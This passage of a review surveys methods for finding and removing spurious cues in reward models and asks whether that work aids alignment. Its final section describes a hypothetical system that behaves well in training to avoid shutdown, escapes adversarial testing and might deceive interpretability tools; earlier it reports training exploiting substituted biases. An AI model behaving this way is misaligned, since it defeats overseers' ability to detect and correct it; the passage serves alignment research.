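Many remedies can't remove a spurious cue unless someone has identified it first. For example, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, find neurons whose activity correlates with a predefined bias and suppress them. Like SHIFT, this method works inside the network. They edit less than 2% of the neurons and report that small reward models edited this way produce training data about as useful as a 70-billion-parameter model's.

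Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) show in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that diverse labelers can make unnamed cues identifiable. For example, if one person prefers accurate and long answers and another prefers accurate and polite ones, accuracy is the feature they share. The proof assumes, among other things, that each person's score is a linear function of hidden features, that everyone uses all the true features, and that no spurious feature is common to everyone. If all labelers like long answers, length can't be distinguished from a true feature.

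The labelers therefore serve as the environments, and the method requires a record of who gave which judgement. The evidence for this case is only theoretical so far. In a sycophancy test, the method reached 0.63 accuracy under the worst shift, compared with 0.47 for an ordinary reward model, but it was given the cue to remove.

A language model's idea of what makes an answer good is another source of information. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, ask a language model to list qualities such as factual accuracy, then to rewrite answers so that one quality gets better or worse. They also put two answers under an unrelated question and label them a tie, which teaches the reward model to ignore differences that don't matter. The method doesn't require anyone to list the spurious cues. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models,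 rose by up to 5.4% on average and 13.2% on safety questions.

However, the language model that supplies the standard may have the same biases. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to preferences that a language model gave under written principles discouraging sycophancy. The reward model still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

Experiments on the reward model can reveal cues that nobody listed. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to explain why one answer scored higher than another. To check an explanation, they add the supposed cause to the lower-scoring answer, remove it from the higher-scoring one, and score both again. Both scores moved as predicted for 38% to 48% of the trained model's explanations, compared with 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's.

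This shows what the reward model responds to, but not whether it should respond to it. He and colleagues still have to pick out the causes that seem unrelated to quality before they retrain the reward model. *UNMASK* (2026) illustrates the difficulty. It searched preference data without a predefined list of cues and found length, formatting and, on safety questions, apologetic refusals, among others. Length is plausibly a bias, but refusing a dangerous request may be what people want.

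### When removing one cue strengthens another

Even a correctly identified cue can be hard to remove safely, because training still pushes the language model towards other ways to score well. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (*Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026) trained a small language model with a reward model and a penalty on length. At the strongest penalty, average answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (word pieces), as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Training without the penalty left both confidence and accuracy at their original levels.

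They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can rule this out, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. The same corrected reward model can produce a real improvement with one starting language model and a new bias with another, but the test results will be identical because the fixed answers are. Detecting the difference requires training or selecting with the corrected reward and measuring the resulting answers, including features the correction wasn't meant to change. None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough evidence to certify that it had removed a bias without side effects.

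This is the problem of the tree-chopping agent again: the behaviour that matters appears only after training has changed what the system does.

### Is this a route to alignment?

In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022), Armstrong describes a continuum from deciding whether a repainted car is still a car to handling changes so deep that it's unclear how an old concept should apply. On this view, work on image classifiers and simple games is practice for extending human values to situations nobody has foreseen. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add that more capable AI systems should also be better at finding the rare situations that expose a wrong goal, which is a reason for optimism.

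There are also good reasons to doubt that finding these cues will help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that measures which usually improve generalization can be useless or harmful against goal misgeneralization. If an agent plans with a biased idea of what is valuable, a better model of the world helps it pursue the wrong goal more competently. Diverse training data has limits too. Shah and colleagues note that many conditions, such as the absence of a pandemic, stay fixed throughout training, and that it's hard to anticipate which of them will matter.

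Shah and colleagues' most serious case is a system that pursues an unwanted goal but behaves well in training because it knows that people might otherwise shut it down. Its regret would be low on every level it recognizes as training, so an adversary searching for high-regret levels would find none unless it could build one that the system mistook for real use. A spurious feature like colour doesn't adapt to being tested. Shah and colleagues suggest using tools to look inside such a system for signs that it represents its behaviour as unwanted, though they warn that it might learn to deceive those tools too.

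The CoinRun and maze results are therefore useful evidence about agents that learn the wrong goal by accident, which may be a common problem, but they provide little evidence about an agent that can tell when someone is checking its behavior.
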